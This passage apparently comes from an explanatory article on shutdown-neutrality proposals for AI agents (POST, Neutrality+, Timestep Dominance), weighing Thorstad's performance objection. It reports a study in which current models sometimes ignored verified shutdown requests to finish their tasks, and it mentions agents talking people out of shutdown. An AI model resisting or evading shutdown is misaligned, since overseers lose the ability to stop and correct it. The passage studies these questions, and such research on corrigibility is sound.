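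Strict priorities also work badly when outcomes are uncertain. A robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is an easier case because the instruction is clear, provided something can take over safely, as a pilot does from an autopilot. Their model stops the agent from disobeying a shutdown instruction, but it does not cover an agent that talks people out of giving one.

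### The cost in performance

Thorstad argues that POST makes agents perform worse. In his example, an episode lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more, enough to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets both coins, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the longer episode offers a thousand coins. Both agents get the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares each agent only with what is possible at the episode length it chose.

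He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores how not paying affects their chance of going to jail.

Cullen and colleagues had already conceded that the expected number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They chose the other measure because an agent that maximised coins would prefer longer trajectories and might resist shutdown. Thornley's theory also offers a partial reply. Outside gridworlds, an agent can rarely be sure how long it will run, so it chooses between gambles. Neutrality+ then requires it to pursue its goals effectively at every length rather than choose at random.

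This answers the complaint about random choice, but not the complaint about ignoring the benefits of a longer life. Suppose a rover can give up 1 unit of value to lower its chance of sinking into sand from 0.5 to 0.1, and surviving is worth 100 units more than sinking. The trade would gain it a net 39 units on average. If sinking counts as shutdown, a rover that satisfies Neutrality+ refuses the trade, for the same reason that it refuses to give up value to disable its off switch. Designers could try to teach it to treat accidents differently, but it would then need to distinguish accidents from shutdowns, which POST was meant to make unnecessary.

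Whether the drawback is acceptable depends partly on how often agents would otherwise resist shutdown. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into records of programming work and gave seven current models a way to check that the requests were genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the source of the records. The highest rate for a single model on a single source was 11.7 per cent, and it rose to 47.5 per cent without the check.

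These figures partly support Thorstad, since giving models a way to verify requests removed much of the non-compliance without any training in neutrality. But some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway, sometimes because they wanted to finish the task. The tests also gave models no chance to sacrifice anything to make shutdown less likely before anybody asked for it, which Timestep Dominance and Neutrality+ forbid.
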